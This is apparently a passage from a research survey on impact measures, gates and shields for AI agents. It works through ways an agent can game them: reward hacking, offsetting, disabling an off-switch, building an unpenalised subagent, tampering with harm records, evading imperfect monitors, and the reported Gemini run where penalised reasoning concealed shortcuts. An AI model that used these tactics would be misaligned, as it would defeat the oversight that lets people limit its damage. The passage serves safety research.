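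An agent can also be warned when it is about to act. When a call crosses a soft threshold in Du and colleagues' system, the system holds the call and prompts the agent to reconsider. In one benchmark, these thresholds stopped most of the attacks that got past the hard rules. But because the system paused the agent as well as warning it, we can't tell how much of the effect came from the warning.

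None of these studies gave an agent a numerical impact figure, and none gave the same agents the same information both as a warning and through a gate. Robinson and colleagues came closest when they compared their reminder with the vigilance harness, but only the harness also collected ratings and an unadvised choice. Researchers could run a cleaner test by using *BARC-Bench* tasks with no warning, with an accurate statement of the likely effect, with a false one, and with a gate that acts on the accurate statement, then comparing the harm done and the work completed.

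## How can an agent satisfy the measure and still do damage?

A limit on impact prevents damage only if plans with low impact figures also do little damage. An agent games the measure when it scores well while defeating the measure's purpose. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave a formal definition for the case where the score is a reward. They call the reward that the designer wrote down a proxy, and the proxy is hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, such that

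proxy reward of π < proxy reward of π′, but true reward of π > true reward of π′

An agent that switches from π to π′ then raises its score and makes the result worse.

Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. If the proxy gives one point each for the attic and the bedroom and nothing for the kitchen, no choice of rooms scores higher than another while being worth less. If the proxy rewards only the attic, cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning the bedroom and kitchen, although it is worth half as much.

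Few proxies pass this test once a policy may choose between actions at random. Skalse and colleagues prove that, over all such policies, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does, or if either the proxy or the true reward is the same for every policy. Suppose that on the server, the impact figures are 0.03 for clearing the cache, 0.3 for deleting some old logs and 0.6 for deleting the second team's folder, and the real damage is 1, 10 and 100. The figures rank the three deletions correctly. But an agent that deletes the folder 40% of the time and clears the cache the rest of the time has an average impact of 0.26 and average damage of 40.6. An agent that always deletes the logs has a higher average impact, 0.3, but does only 10 in damage. A cap of 0.3 on each action prevents this because the agent can then never delete the folder.

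Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition of a hackable proxy is strict. It includes the harmless case in which a policy that scores low on the proxy would do enormous good. For example, a proxy for washing dishes might give a low score to solving climate change, but an agent learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to do that. An agent may also never find the flaw in a hackable proxy. In earlier experiments cited by Skalse and colleagues, training on deliberately imperfect proxies led to reward hacking in five of nine settings. Reward hacking can start suddenly after the proxy and the true reward have risen together, so a good early test is weak evidence that it won't happen later.

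*Correlated Proxies* (2024) calls the definition too restrictive and argues for a threshold. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses a version in which the proxy has to correlate with the true reward under some reference policy. The proxy is hackable if maximizing it gives a worse true result than the reference policy. On the server, the reference could be a careful administrator who clears only caches. An agent has gamed the measure in this sense if it frees more space with a lower impact figure but leaves the server in worse condition than the administrator would.

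### Stopping other people's changes

Under the starting-state baseline, an agent has a reason to prevent changes other people make. Researchers call this interference, or clinginess. Suppose a colleague's script will delete an obsolete archive tonight, and the agent has no way to restore it. If half of all possible states contain the archive, losing it creates a deviation of 0.5 under relative reachability at every later step. With λ at 1, the agent would lose 50 points over 100 steps unless it blocked the script.

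In Krakovna and colleagues' Sushi world, taking the dish off the belt didn't shorten the agent's route, so the penalty was the only reason to do it. The cruder unreachability measure caused no interference there, but only because the belt made the starting state unreachable whatever the agent did. Its penalty was therefore always at the maximum, and interfering couldn't reduce it.

The usual fix is the inaction baseline, which already includes the script's deletion of the archive. But it can weaken protection of the off-switch. When Krakovna and colleagues let an agent choose whether to disable its off-switch, every penalty with a starting-state baseline stopped the agent from doing so, probably because disabling the switch was irreversible. With the inaction baseline, penalties that counted only losses let the agent disable the switch, as they did in Turner and colleagues' tests.

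An agent can also cause damage through people who respond to it. If the agent writes a report and the second team reads it and then deletes its own folder, the designer has to decide whether to count that deletion as the agent's impact. An agent penalized for other people's reactions has a reason to keep them from reacting at all, but without that penalty it can do damage through them, for instance by misleading them. Any rule between these extremes requires a judgment about which kinds of influence are acceptable, and that judgment can't be derived from a formula for distance.

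### Undoing the task

The inaction baseline creates a different problem, called offsetting, in which the agent undoes the good it was asked to do. Suppose an agent earns 50 points for copying the second team's folder off a disk just before the disk fails. Without the agent, the folder would be gone, so a measure that counts gains as well as losses treats the copy as a deviation of, for example, 0.6 at every step. The agent has already earned its 50 points, and with λ at 1 and 20 steps left, it loses 12 points if it keeps the copy but only 0.6 if it deletes the copy after one step.

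One way to prevent offsetting is to penalize only changes the agent can't reverse. In Krakovna and colleagues' Vase world, undiscounted relative reachability that counted only losses gave no penalty for lifting the vase, because the agent could always put it back. The agent therefore had nothing to offset. Every version that also counted gains led to offsetting. But this fix removes the penalty for reversible changes that take a lot of time or resources to undo, and counting only losses is what left the off-switch unprotected.

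The more common fix is the stepwise inaction baseline, which would penalize deleting the copy as a new change. However, it also removes any reason for the agent to reverse an accident, and a single step is too short to reveal most consequences.

### Effects that come late or spread thin

An agent could schedule the second team's folder for deletion in 30 days. The stepwise baseline misses this for the same reason that it misses the vase on the belt. The inaction rollouts in Krakovna and colleagues' design catch it by comparing the two branches on every future day. If each step is a day, the comparison k days ahead has a weight of

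(1 − γ) × γᵏ

where γ is the discount factor. The agent could cancel the deletion at any time before day 30, so the goals become less attainable only from then on. The weights from day 30 onward add up to γ³⁰. With γ at 0.99, that is 0.74, and a loss of 0.6 counts as 0.44. With γ at 0.9, it is only 0.04. The loss then counts as 0.025, and the action passes a cap of 0.1. A program that compared the branches only once, after a week, would find no difference at all.

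A higher γ counts late damage more fully, but it also makes the measured impact depend on a forecast of other people's work over a month. In a chaotic environment, almost any action could then exceed the limit.

A single action can also do damage that is spread too thinly for the measure to count. Suppose an agent starts a background process that delays each of 5,000 employees by one second a day. Each person loses about 0.003% of an eight-hour day. If the measure rounds changes below 0.1% to zero, the total impact is zero, although the staff together lose 83 minutes a day. Removing the rounding would fix this example, but a designer who ranks low impact strictly above the task needs some rounding, because otherwise the agent couldn't do something as minor as clearing a cache.

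Gains can also offset losses if a measure adds up the agent's options before comparing them. Krakovna and colleagues discuss empowerment, which measures how much control an agent has over its future. If an agent destroys a vase by putting it on the conveyor belt in place of the sushi, it can no longer reach states with an intact vase, but it can now reach states with the sushi. Its empowerment can stay the same, so a penalty on lost empowerment might be zero. Relative reachability avoids this by comparing states one at a time and ignoring the gains.

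### A helper that the measure does not count

Attainable utility preservation (AUP) measures impact by what the agent itself could achieve. Armstrong's *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* shows that an agent can keep this measure steady while a subagent, a second robot that the agent has built, does the work.

His gridworld contains a robot, A, and two buttons. A receives its task reward the first time any robot steps on the blue button. The only auxiliary goal also gives a reward once, when any robot steps on the red button. If A is d moves from the red button, the attainable value of that goal is γᵈ. A starts eight moves away, so with an illustrative γ of 0.9, the value is 0.43. Nothing moves by itself, so the comparison value under the inaction baseline stays at 0.43.

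Suppose first that the penalty counts only increases in A's power over the red button. The short route to the blue button passes beside the red one. A could press the red button in one move from there, so the attainable value is 0.9 and the penalty is 0.47 × λ. If λ is high, A takes a longer route that never comes within eight moves of the red button. If that route takes 20 moves, the discounted reward is 0.9²⁰, or 0.12.

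A can also assemble a second robot, B, from three nearby pieces. If this takes five moves and B then needs ten moves along the short route, the reward is 0.9¹⁵, or 0.21. A receives no penalty, even when B is beside the red button. A is still eight moves from the button and can't make B step on it, so A's attainable value is still 0.43.

This works only if A gives up control of B. If B obeyed orders, A could send B onto the red button when B was one move away, and the attainable value would jump to 0.9. B's choice of route is also limited, because if the short route ran over the red button, A could wait for B to press it, and the attainable value would rise from 0.43 to 1 as B approached. Armstrong concludes that the penalty no longer limits what the robots are able to do to the red button, only what they actually do to it.

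When the measure counts losses, control over B has the opposite effect and helps A avoid a penalty. In another version of the grid, B gets legs only if A gives up its own, and A then can't reach the red button by itself. If B is independent and never presses the button, the attainable value falls to zero and A is penalized. But if B obeys A, the value survives because A can still send B to the button.

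| What the penalty counts | B is independent | B obeys A |
|---|---|---|
| Increases in A's power | No penalty if B only passes the red button | Penalty, because A could order B onto it |
| Decreases in A's power | Penalty if A gives B its only legs | No penalty while B can reach the red button soon enough |
| Both | No penalty if A keeps its legs and stays where it is | No penalty if B always takes eight moves to carry out the order |

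In the bottom right-hand corner, B must be obedient and slow so that A's power neither rises nor falls. Armstrong compares this to carrying very little cash but keeping a bank card to withdraw more at any time.

The stepwise baseline does worse because it doesn't penalize doing nothing. Once B is running, A can stay idle forever while B acts without restriction. A could be penalized only for building B, and Armstrong shows that A can avoid that penalty too, by building B to wait until B can no longer affect A's own route to the red button.

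Inaction rollouts restore part of the protection. After building B, A is idle in both the simulated future and the real one, so B can't tell them apart and has to behave well in both. The result is roughly the same as under the ordinary inaction baseline. A rollout that assumes A will do something else fails, because B can behave well in the simulated future and differently in the real one.

The same underlying problem can arise with only one robot. The AUP penalty depends on what the agent could do in future, so the agent can lower it by restricting its own future actions. If A could prevent itself from turning while it walked, it could walk straight past the red button without ever being able to press it.

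One reply is to count B's abilities as part of A's. The designer would then have to define which objects are helpers, and Armstrong doubts that anyone can do this in advance. For example, A could set a boulder rolling toward the blue button. Asking what would happen if the boulder decided to turn toward the red button makes no sense, but a robot with a fixed program can't decide to turn either.

Another reply is to add more auxiliary goals, since B would have to leave all of them about as attainable as before. Armstrong agrees that this adds many constraints, but points out that a capable agent in the real world also has many more ways to meet them. B also only has to make the penalty lower than it would be if A did the task directly. This seems right in principle, but we can't tell from a gridworld worked out by hand whether a trained agent would discover such a helper.

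An outside source can handle this problem better because it can calculate what other people could achieve instead of what the agent could achieve. Deleting the second team's folder stops the team from finishing its project, no matter which robot does it or who controls that robot. The source would still have to predict, when A builds B, how B will behave. It would also protect less well than AUP against an agent that accumulates power without yet harming anyone, unless the list of goals includes people's ability to stop the agent and its helpers.

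### What changes when the source is outside

Moving the calculation outside the agent stops the agent from rewriting the formula, choosing a more favorable baseline or labeling the folder as a cache. But if an outside program uses the same formula, the agent has the same reasons as before to interfere, offset and delay.

How the impact figure is used to limit the agent matters more for interference and offsetting. A penalty rewards the agent for every reduction in its measured impact, including reductions nobody wants. A gate that compares each action with a default for that action gives the agent no credit for deleting the copy it has just rescued, so the agent gains nothing by offsetting. It would gain again under a budget that is restored when it reverses its actions. A cap on the total change since the starting state can also bring back interference, because once colleagues' changes have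 used up the cap, the agent can't work unless it reverses some of them.

Delayed effects may be harder for an outside source to catch, because the agent knows its plan while the source may see only the next command. In Muruaga's design, a helper's account starts with the impact already counted against its delegator. This works for helpers that pass through the same gate, but not for a script that runs next month without it, which is closer to Armstrong's boulder.

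### Tampering with the data or the record

Using an outside source to measure impact also gives the agent more to tamper with. The source needs data about the world, and often a record of past harm to learn from. An agent that changes either one can lower its measured impact without exploiting any flaw in the baseline or the deviation measure.

Skalse and colleagues describe a robot that was supposed to grasp an object in front of a camera but learned to place itself between the camera and the object, so that the learned reward model wrongly rewarded it. The equivalent on the server would be an agent that could alter the register of who owns each folder. Skalse and colleagues treat such tampering as a special case of reward hacking. They consider the boundary imprecise, since a reward function could also penalize tampering if the state description included its effects. The distinction is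 still useful in practice, because a better formula for the measure doesn't help if the source that calculates it receives false data.

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* models how an agent could tamper with the record of harm. It divides the state that follows an action into a harm indicator and everything else. The record matches the indicator except in certain conditions that are hard to reach. An agent that reaches one of these conditions can do harm while the record shows none.

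Two theories fit the record equally well for a predictor that learns from it. One is that the record shows whether harm occurred, and the other is that it shows only whether somebody recorded harm. As long as the recording is accurate, both theories make the same predictions, so no amount of data changes their relative probability.

Suppose the agent deletes the folder and the record shows no harm. If that entry had a probability of 5% under the first theory and 95% under the second, the probability of the first theory drops from 50% to 5%. After another such entry, it is below 0.3%. The predictor has learned correctly from its data, so it now predicts what the record will show instead of what will happen to the folder.

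The paper's remedy has to work before the first successful tampering. If α is low enough, the guardrail that uses the highest harm estimate from its remaining theories will very probably keep both of these theories for as long as the recording works. If the first theory also classes tampering as a harm, the guardrail can block the first attempt. The drawback is overcaution, which a very low α caused in the slot-machine game.

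The same weakness affects methods that adjust the penalty weight after observing harm, such as Overman and Bayati's controller. When a harmful action is recorded as harmless, the controller lowers the weight, λ, which loosens the limit.

### When training penalizes what shows

An agent might also learn to cause damage the source doesn't detect, without altering any record. In *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, Baum (2026) analyzes the incentives of an agent that earns reward for completing a mission and loses reward when an imperfect monitor detects a violation. If violations bring more expected reward than compliance, even after penalties, training can favor an agent that treats safety rules as obstacles.

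With the server's original rewards, the agent gets 40 for clearing the cache and 400 for deleting the folder, but loses 800 if the source detects the deletion. If the source detects a share p of deletions, deleting the folder has an expected reward of 400 − 800p, which is more than 40 whenever p is below 0.45. Training can then make the agent's deletions harder to detect, which further raises the expected reward for deleting. Baum argues that more training can therefore reduce safety, and that a better monitor helps but doesn't remove the incentive. He also argues that separate training in following rules may not be enough, because an agent that can tell the two kinds of training apart may learn to follow the rules in only one of them.

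Using a gate during training doesn't necessarily solve this. If a blocked agent can clear the cache instead, attempting a deletion earns it 400 when the gate misses the attempt and 40 when the gate catches it. The attempt is then worthwhile at any detection rate below 100%, unless training penalizes blocked attempts.

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning. The penalty concealed more of the shortcuts. The model's open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61%, while the share it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

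Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), explains that the 61% is a fall in the frequency of words related to hacking. Over the same training, features of the solutions that are associated with reward hacking became 26% more common. If those features track the number of shortcuts, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start, there were 126 at the end, and the number the model didn't mention rose from 11 to 46. Anyone who judged the run by the model's vocabulary would have concluded that it was improving.

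In a comparable run where the model's reasoning was not visible, its mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. Google takes this as evidence that the direct pressure on the reasoning caused the drop. This was a small run and not part of any production model.

The result applies to impact measures only by analogy, because the penalty was on what the model wrote about its shortcuts, and no outside source calculated how much the model had changed the world. A program that counts the files left on a disk gets the same count whether or not the agent mentions deleting any. The analogy is much closer for a source that bases its figure on the agent's stated plan or stated reasons for a tool call, because training can change that text without changing what the agent does to the files.

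## How can the source and its enforcement be checked?

A flawed formula or false data can make an impact figure misleading, and an agent that bypasses the gate can ignore the figure. No single test covers all of these failures, so a designer has to answer four questions, each with its own kind of evidence.

| Question | Evidence that can answer it | On the server |
|---|---|---|
| Does the measure track the effects people care about? | Comparing impact figures with people's own judgments of the damage | Asking the second team how bad each deletion was |
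| Is the source accurate and honest? | Auditing its figures against what happened, and recording who supplied them | Trying to restore a folder that the source rates as recoverable |
| Does every action pass through the gate? | Reviewing the agent's permissions, trying to get around the gate, and comparing separate logs | Searching the disk's own log for deletions that the gate never received |
| Does the gate apply the rule as written? | Testing the program, or proving it correct | Checking that the gate refuses every call above the cap |

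Waghmare and Sufi ran 738 checks on the program that applies their reversibility classes, and it gave the expected class every time. But they had derived the expected classes from the same rules the program applies, so the checks could not have caught a wrong rule. They also did not test whether an agent could tamper with the gate.

### Testing the measure and its source

In a simulation, researchers can compare a measure with a hidden score for real damage, as they did in the gridworld experiments. On a real server, the second team would have to judge the damage. In both cases, the test should include actions an agent chose while the limit was in force, because a measure can stop matching people's judgments once a system optimizes for it. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues warn of this in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024).

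A source's accuracy is easier to test, because people can try out its claims. Waghmare and Sufi did this for a few of the labels in their registry. One label, R1, means fully restorable, and the registry gives it to a tool that saves changes in Git, a program that keeps successive versions of files. When they saved changes while Git was still combining two versions, the documented way to undo the save did not restore everything. Someone who only reads the documentation can miss such details. In their review, an AI system suggested rating a browser search tool as having no effect, and overlooked an option that makes the tool write a file.

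Audits like these cover only a sample. If an auditor checks 1,000 randomly chosen figures and finds no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, at 95% confidence. A dishonest source could also misreport only the one folder that matters. Dalrymple and colleagues note that if the source is an AI model, someone could have planted a flaw in it that is cryptographically hard to detect without knowing what triggers it. If a predictor comes with a mathematical guarantee, such as the Bayesian bound, someone still has to check the guarantee's assumptions.

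### Where a label comes from

When tests can't show that a source is honest, a designer can at least find out who supplied its figures. According to the Model Context Protocol blog, the rule that clients must treat a tool's labels as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server was a compromise. When the labels were proposed, one of the protocol's creators asked how a client could use information it couldn't trust, and another reviewer wanted clients to ignore labels from untrusted servers. In the final standard, every label is a hint, and each client decides how much weight to give it.

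A company could use labels from its own servers to decide which calls run without confirmation, and only display labels from unknown servers. In practice, most clients trust any server that a user has installed.

The damage from a false label depends on what the client does with it. If a delete tool is falsely marked as read-only, the client may run it without confirmation. Falsely marking a harmless tool as destructive only causes an unnecessary warning. A cautious client could accept labels from anyone if they make it stricter, but only from sources it trusts if they make it more lenient.

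The blog also distinguishes hints, which inform a decision, from contracts, which enforce one. If a label is useful only when it is true, the blog recommends enforcing the property it describes elsewhere, such as in the system that grants permissions. An impact figure used to allow or block an action is much closer to a contract than to a hint.

A label can be wrong even when its author is known. Waghmare and Sufi's registry has known authors, but their own review contradicted about half of the ratings it covered. A genuine label may also describe an older version of a tool. In *Safeguarded AI*, the May 2026 plan for a British research programme, Ammann raises the same problem for mathematical proofs, because people who did not produce a proof need a good reason to believe that it is about the system they are dealing with.

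### A world model, a specification and a verifier

Dalrymple and colleagues argue that testing alone can't justify high confidence in very capable AI. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months before release, yet users got around its safety precautions within a day. Dalrymple and colleagues compare this to bridge building, where about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and the rate fell below 0.4% per decade only after engineers had better theory.

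The approach called "guaranteed safe AI" has three components. The world model describes mathematically how the AI system's outputs affect the world. The safety specification states which effects are acceptable. The verifier produces a guarantee that the system meets the specification, provided the world behaves as the model describes. This guarantee can be a proof that no violation will occur or an upper limit on the probability of one.

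An impact measure can be part of the specification. On the server, the specification could require the agent's work on any day to have at most a one in 10,000 chance of an impact above 0.1. The world model would predict what happens after each action and what would have happened without it, and the verifier would check the difference against the cap. Ammann mentions a specification of nearly this form, which limits the probability of a harmful outcome compared with doing nothing.

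A cap suits this scheme better than an open-ended penalty because Dalrymple and colleagues want a system to be able to fully satisfy its specification, so that it has no reason to keep optimizing.

An untrusted AI system can write the proof, because checking a proof is much easier than finding one. A checker may need only a few hundred lines of code, which people can inspect. Ammann points out that trust then depends on the specification and the assumptions around it, so people have to examine those most carefully.

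The most difficult assumption is that the world model is accurate. If it leaves out a program that overwrites backups every night, a proof that the second team can always recover its files may be logically correct but wrong about the server. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple bound for this. If the model has at most a probability ε of being wrong at each of n steps, a property proved in the model holds in reality with a probability of at least

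(1 − ε)ⁿ

With ε at 0.1% and 1,000 actions, the guaranteed probability is only 37%. A 99% guarantee would require an ε of about 0.001%.

People are especially hard to model. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that the model list everything a person might do, without assigning probabilities, and that the verifier check every possibility. For example, the second team might edit its folder, move it or delete its own backup. The proof would then not depend on predicting the team's choice, but a longer list of possibilities makes it harder to prove any action safe.

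A critic could object that the world is too complex for any model to support such proofs. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a model can include its own uncertainty, and that every safety method depends on assumptions about the world, which a model at least makes explicit. They also argue that if AI can reliably carry out complicated dangerous plans, people should be able to build sufficiently accurate models of the world. This last argument works better for a scheming superintelligence than for ordinary accidents, because an agent can delete the wrong folder without an accurate model of the world.

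### What has come of the programme

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) put £59 million into a programme based on these ideas, which Dalrymple directed. The original 2024 plan aimed to show that advanced AI could do economically valuable work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees, and to build agreement that powerful AI should be deployed only behind a verified "gatekeeper".

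The programme has since narrowed. In November 2025, Dalrymple cancelled the selection of a team to develop specialized AI for the scheme because he expected ordinary frontier models to gain many of the same abilities soon, according to ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025). The £18 million set aside for that team went to tools for modelling and proof. ARIA later dropped a planned second round of projects on physical systems and moved the programme's focus to cybersecurity, according to its web page *Safeguarded AI*. Ammann, who replaced Dalrymple as director, writes that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme runs until the end of 2027.

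Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration in 2025 was a formally verified firewall, which would protect connections between parts of systems such as power grids. A firewall is much easier to verify than a general agent, because its specification only has to cover the data that passes through it. Modelling a larger part of the world takes more effort. In one of the programme's earlier projects, on pharmaceutical supply chains, the team interviewed more than 80 people in the industry while working on mathematical models of the supply process.

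### Shielding

A shield is a gate that a program derives from a formal model of the environment. It blocks any action that could make it impossible to keep a rule later, even if the action doesn't break the rule immediately.

Suppose the rule on the server is that at least one complete copy of the second team's files must always exist. At midnight, a backup program replaces the old backup with whatever is in the folder. If the agent empties the folder at 10 p.m., the rule still holds because the backup exists, so a gate that looks only one step ahead would allow the deletion. But restoring the files from the backup takes three hours, so nobody can finish before midnight, when the program will replace the last copy with an empty folder.

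To build the shield, a program starts from the states that break the rule and works backward, marking every state from which the agent can't be sure of avoiding them. Here, the marked states include any in which the folder is empty, nobody has started to restore it and less than three hours remain. The shield then blocks every action that could lead to a marked state. It would let the agent empty the folder at 8 p.m., but if the folder were still empty at 9 p.m., it would allow only the restoration.

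The guarantee is strong. A shielded agent never breaks the rule, however it was trained and whatever it is trying to do. However, this depends on several conditions:

- The model includes everything that could happen, such as an administrator running the backup early.
- The agent starts in a state from which it can still keep the rule.
- The shield observes the current state correctly.
- Every action passes through the shield, which can stop it in time.

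If the model contains probabilities, a shield can instead keep the chance of a violation below a limit. A shield can also enforce an impact budget if the designer makes the running total part of the state. Like relative reachability, shields are hard to use in practice when there are many states. The example keeps the number small by recording only the time, whether the folder is full and whether a restoration is under way. This is safe only if nothing left out affects the rule.

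### What no guard can promise

A shield is possible because a program can search every state in a finite model. But agents also write scripts, and no program can search everything an arbitrary script might do. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) explains what this means for a guard that inspects a language model's output before anyone uses it.

A rule is decidable if some algorithm can take any output and correctly report, in finite time, whether it breaks the rule. The theorem states that, for a language model that can produce every finite string of text, a computable guard can block every forbidden output and pass every permitted one exactly when the rule is decidable.

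If the rule is decidable, the guard can enforce it perfectly by running the algorithm that decides it. Conversely, a perfect guard would provide such an algorithm, because one could test any string by searching for a prompt that leads the model to produce it and then checking whether the guard blocks it.

Many rules about effects are undecidable. For example, a rule might forbid any script that would delete the second team's folder. For any program, there is a script that first simulates the program and then deletes the folder. That script deletes the folder exactly when the program finishes. A perfect guard could therefore be used to tell whether any given program finishes, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do that for all programs.

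Every guard for an undecidable rule misjudges infinitely many outputs. If a guard blocks every forbidden output, it also blocks infinitely many permitted ones, and better engineering can't change this. But the theorem doesn't show that guards make many mistakes in ordinary use, and it leaves designers several options.

They can use a conservative rule that blocks some harmless actions. For example, a guard might pass only scripts that consist of a few approved commands and contain no loops. This would stop every script that deletes the folder, along with many useful ones. Limiting how long a script can run also helps, because the guard can then run it in a sandbox for that long and see what it does.

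They can also accept a small error rate. Amer and colleagues show that for any fixed pattern of use, some guard blocks every forbidden output and hardly ever blocks a permitted one, although no general method can construct these guards. They recommend that policymakers who define a forbidden output by its meaning or effect state a tolerated error rate, the expected use and the expected attacker. The attacker matters because a guard that is accurate on average can still fail against deliberate attacks. If one use in 1,000 comes from an attacker, a tenth of the attacks succeed and each success costs at least $1 million, the expected loss is at least $100 per use, even if the guard rarely makes mistakes in ordinary use.

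A third option is to control the script while it runs. A monitor that observes every action and can stop each one can wait for the delete command and block it, so it doesn't need to predict whether the script will ever try to delete the folder. Amer and colleagues prove that such a monitor can be exact if the designer can list the forbidden actions. The monitor loses this advantage when the harm lies in what the agent writes. If the agent saves a new script that another program will run next month, the monitor has to judge the script's text in advance, unless it also controls that program.

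These results also help to distinguish a script's true impact from its calculated impact. No algorithm can determine, for every possible script, how much the script will eventually change the world. But if the source calculates impact with a procedure that always finishes, such as a registry lookup or a fixed-length simulation, a gate can exactly enforce a limit of 0.1 on the result, though the result may still differ from the true impact.

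The acting agent raises a similar problem. Nayebi proves that no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary agent modified by an attacker will ever violate its safety conditions. But an auditor can efficiently certify the answer for a limited number of steps, and can use a zero-knowledge proof to show that the agent passed without revealing how it works.

### Proving that the gate works

Of the four questions, whether the gate applies its rule is the one that can be answered most completely with mathematics. The rule is short and exact: forward a call only if its impact figure is at or below the cap.

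Until recently, proving even simple programs correct was too expensive for most projects. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Claude, in collaboration with the company Theorem, proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone undetected for years. The libraries come from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that tests software by feeding it large numbers of unusual inputs. The proofs run to 180 million lines (Smith, 2026, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source*) and are about the compiled code, which is what a computer runs.

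The proofs cover 239 of the project's test programs, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). They show that each program finishes without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check on any input smaller than 64 megabytes. Testing can show this only for the inputs somebody tries. Waghmare and Sufi's 738 checks, for instance, covered 633 different inputs.

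A designer would have to prove more than that the gate never crashes, since a gate that approved every call would never crash either. The additional claim would still concern only the program's inputs and outputs, and similar methods could probably prove it. It is much harder to see what a designer would prove about the impact measure. The designer would first need an exact definition of the effects people care about, and anyone who had that definition could use it instead of the measure.

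Proofs about code also depend on assumptions. Claude's proofs apply to a model of a particular kind of processor running Linux. Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware.

A proof about the gate also doesn't cover actions that never reach it. The simplest protection is to give only the gate permission to delete files, so the agent has to go through it. The operating system must then stop the agent from getting that permission some other way. This is possible in principle. Ammann cites seL4, a small, formally verified operating-system core that withstood sustained attacks by expert testers in real systems, including a manned helicopter. But most agents run on far larger systems that nobody has fully verified. Testers should also try to get around the gate, especially since Claude has already found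 ways around the limits of a web-fetching tool.

### Before the agent first acts

Much of the evidence about accuracy accumulates only after an agent starts work. Schimpf and Fluri argue in *Open Problems in Negative Side Effect Minimization* that this is too late, because no simulation can fully prepare an agent for its first encounter with the real world. Even a simple task can go badly wrong. For example, a robot fetching coffee could trample a child in its way. They therefore want any method for preventing side effects to work from the agent's first action and to come with a guarantee that states where it applies and which side effects it prevents.

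Schimpf and Fluri reviewed relative reachability, attainable utility preservation (AUP) and the future-tasks method, and found that none fully met this demand. All three need a warm-up period in which the agent learns the values the formula uses. In SafeLife, for example, the AUP agent spent a million steps on this. If the warm-up takes place in a simulation, the values may be wrong for the real world. If it takes place in the real world, nothing prevents damage until it ends. They do credit AUP with some guarantees about how to choose a safe level of impact. They based their case on arguments and ran no experiments.

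An outside source can meet part of the demand, because a registry, a shield and a verified gate can all be ready before the agent starts. A controller that tightens its limit only after harm occurs can't meet that part unless the designer initially sets the limit strictly enough to allow only the safe default.

None of these can guarantee in advance that the source's figures suit a new server, so the designer also needs a way to notice when they don't. Ammann's plan includes monitors that compare events with the world model's predictions. In a self-driving car example, Dalrymple and colleagues add a fallback system with fewer safety rules, which depends on weaker assumptions. Suppose the second team moves its nightly backup from midnight to 10 p.m. The shield would still let the agent empty the folder at 8 p.m., when there is no longer time to restore it. A monitor that had detected the backup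 running at 10 p.m. the night before could restrict the agent to reading files until somebody corrected the model.

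## How do impact limits compare with social norms?

Norms do far more than shields or proofs to stop people from damaging one another's property. A norm is a rule of conduct that a group shares and that its members or institutions uphold by how they respond when someone follows or breaks it. A human contractor hired to clear the server's disk would leave the second team's folder alone, because colleagues and clients condemn deleting other people's files and might not rehire a contractor who did it.

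Most norms prohibit things, such as littering or taking other people's belongings, although a few require an action, such as helping someone who is injured. They leave everything else open, so a person who obeys every norm in an office can still spend the day in many different ways. A reward function, by contrast, ranks every possible action. Norms also belong to groups. For example, few drivers care which side of the road people use, as long as everyone uses the same one.

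Norms change too. In the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *How can researching normativity help us align AI with human values?*, the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield observes that within a year, wearing a mask outdoors went from breaking an unwritten rule to being sensible. Even a written rule can weaken if people ignore it. A driver who sees many cars run a red light on an empty road at night may conclude that doing so is acceptable.

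### Defining what not to do, or learning it

Like social norms, an impact measure restricts an agent without choosing its task. A designer defines the measure in advance, but an agent could learn norms by watching people. If it sees a clean carpet in a busy house, it can infer that people don't walk there in muddy shoes. Learning norms may be easier than learning everything people value, because most people pick up their society's norms but struggle to describe their own values. A group has also already settled on its norms, so the agent doesn't have to weigh members' wishes against each other.

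The contrast between defining limits and learning them is less sharp for attainable utility preservation (AUP). Its formula is fixed but doesn't list forbidden outcomes, and the penalty for an action depends on how the environment works. The same formula can protect a folder on a server and a vase on a conveyor belt. However, a norm-following agent would have to learn which changes people object to, and AUP doesn't.

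Norms have their own gaps. A robot that follows a norm against entering homes uninvited would stay outside even if someone inside needed help in a fire. Many norms are also safe only because people have limited abilities. A norm that encourages saying interesting things does little harm among humans, but a far more persuasive AI system could obey it and manipulate everyone who listened. If capable AI changes the world quickly, norms would have to change as quickly, and an agent with a fixed set of norms would probably find harmful actions that none of them forbids.

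### Filling the gaps in an instruction

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, compare a reward function to a contract. A contract to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 doesn't mention what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop or the peas are rotten. People can't foresee every case, and covering the foreseeable ones takes time and money. Courts also can't verify everything a contract might depend on. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that incomplete reward functions are just as routine as incomplete contracts, and largely unavoidable.

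Incomplete contracts work because people interpret them in light of law and custom. Suppose someone is paid for each box she carries across a room, and a vase appears in her path. She walks around it, although her contract never mentions vases. If she broke it, she might have to pay for it or lose her job, and she would probably feel ashamed. Law and custom also protect her. If her employer locked her out, nobody would expect her to finish the work.

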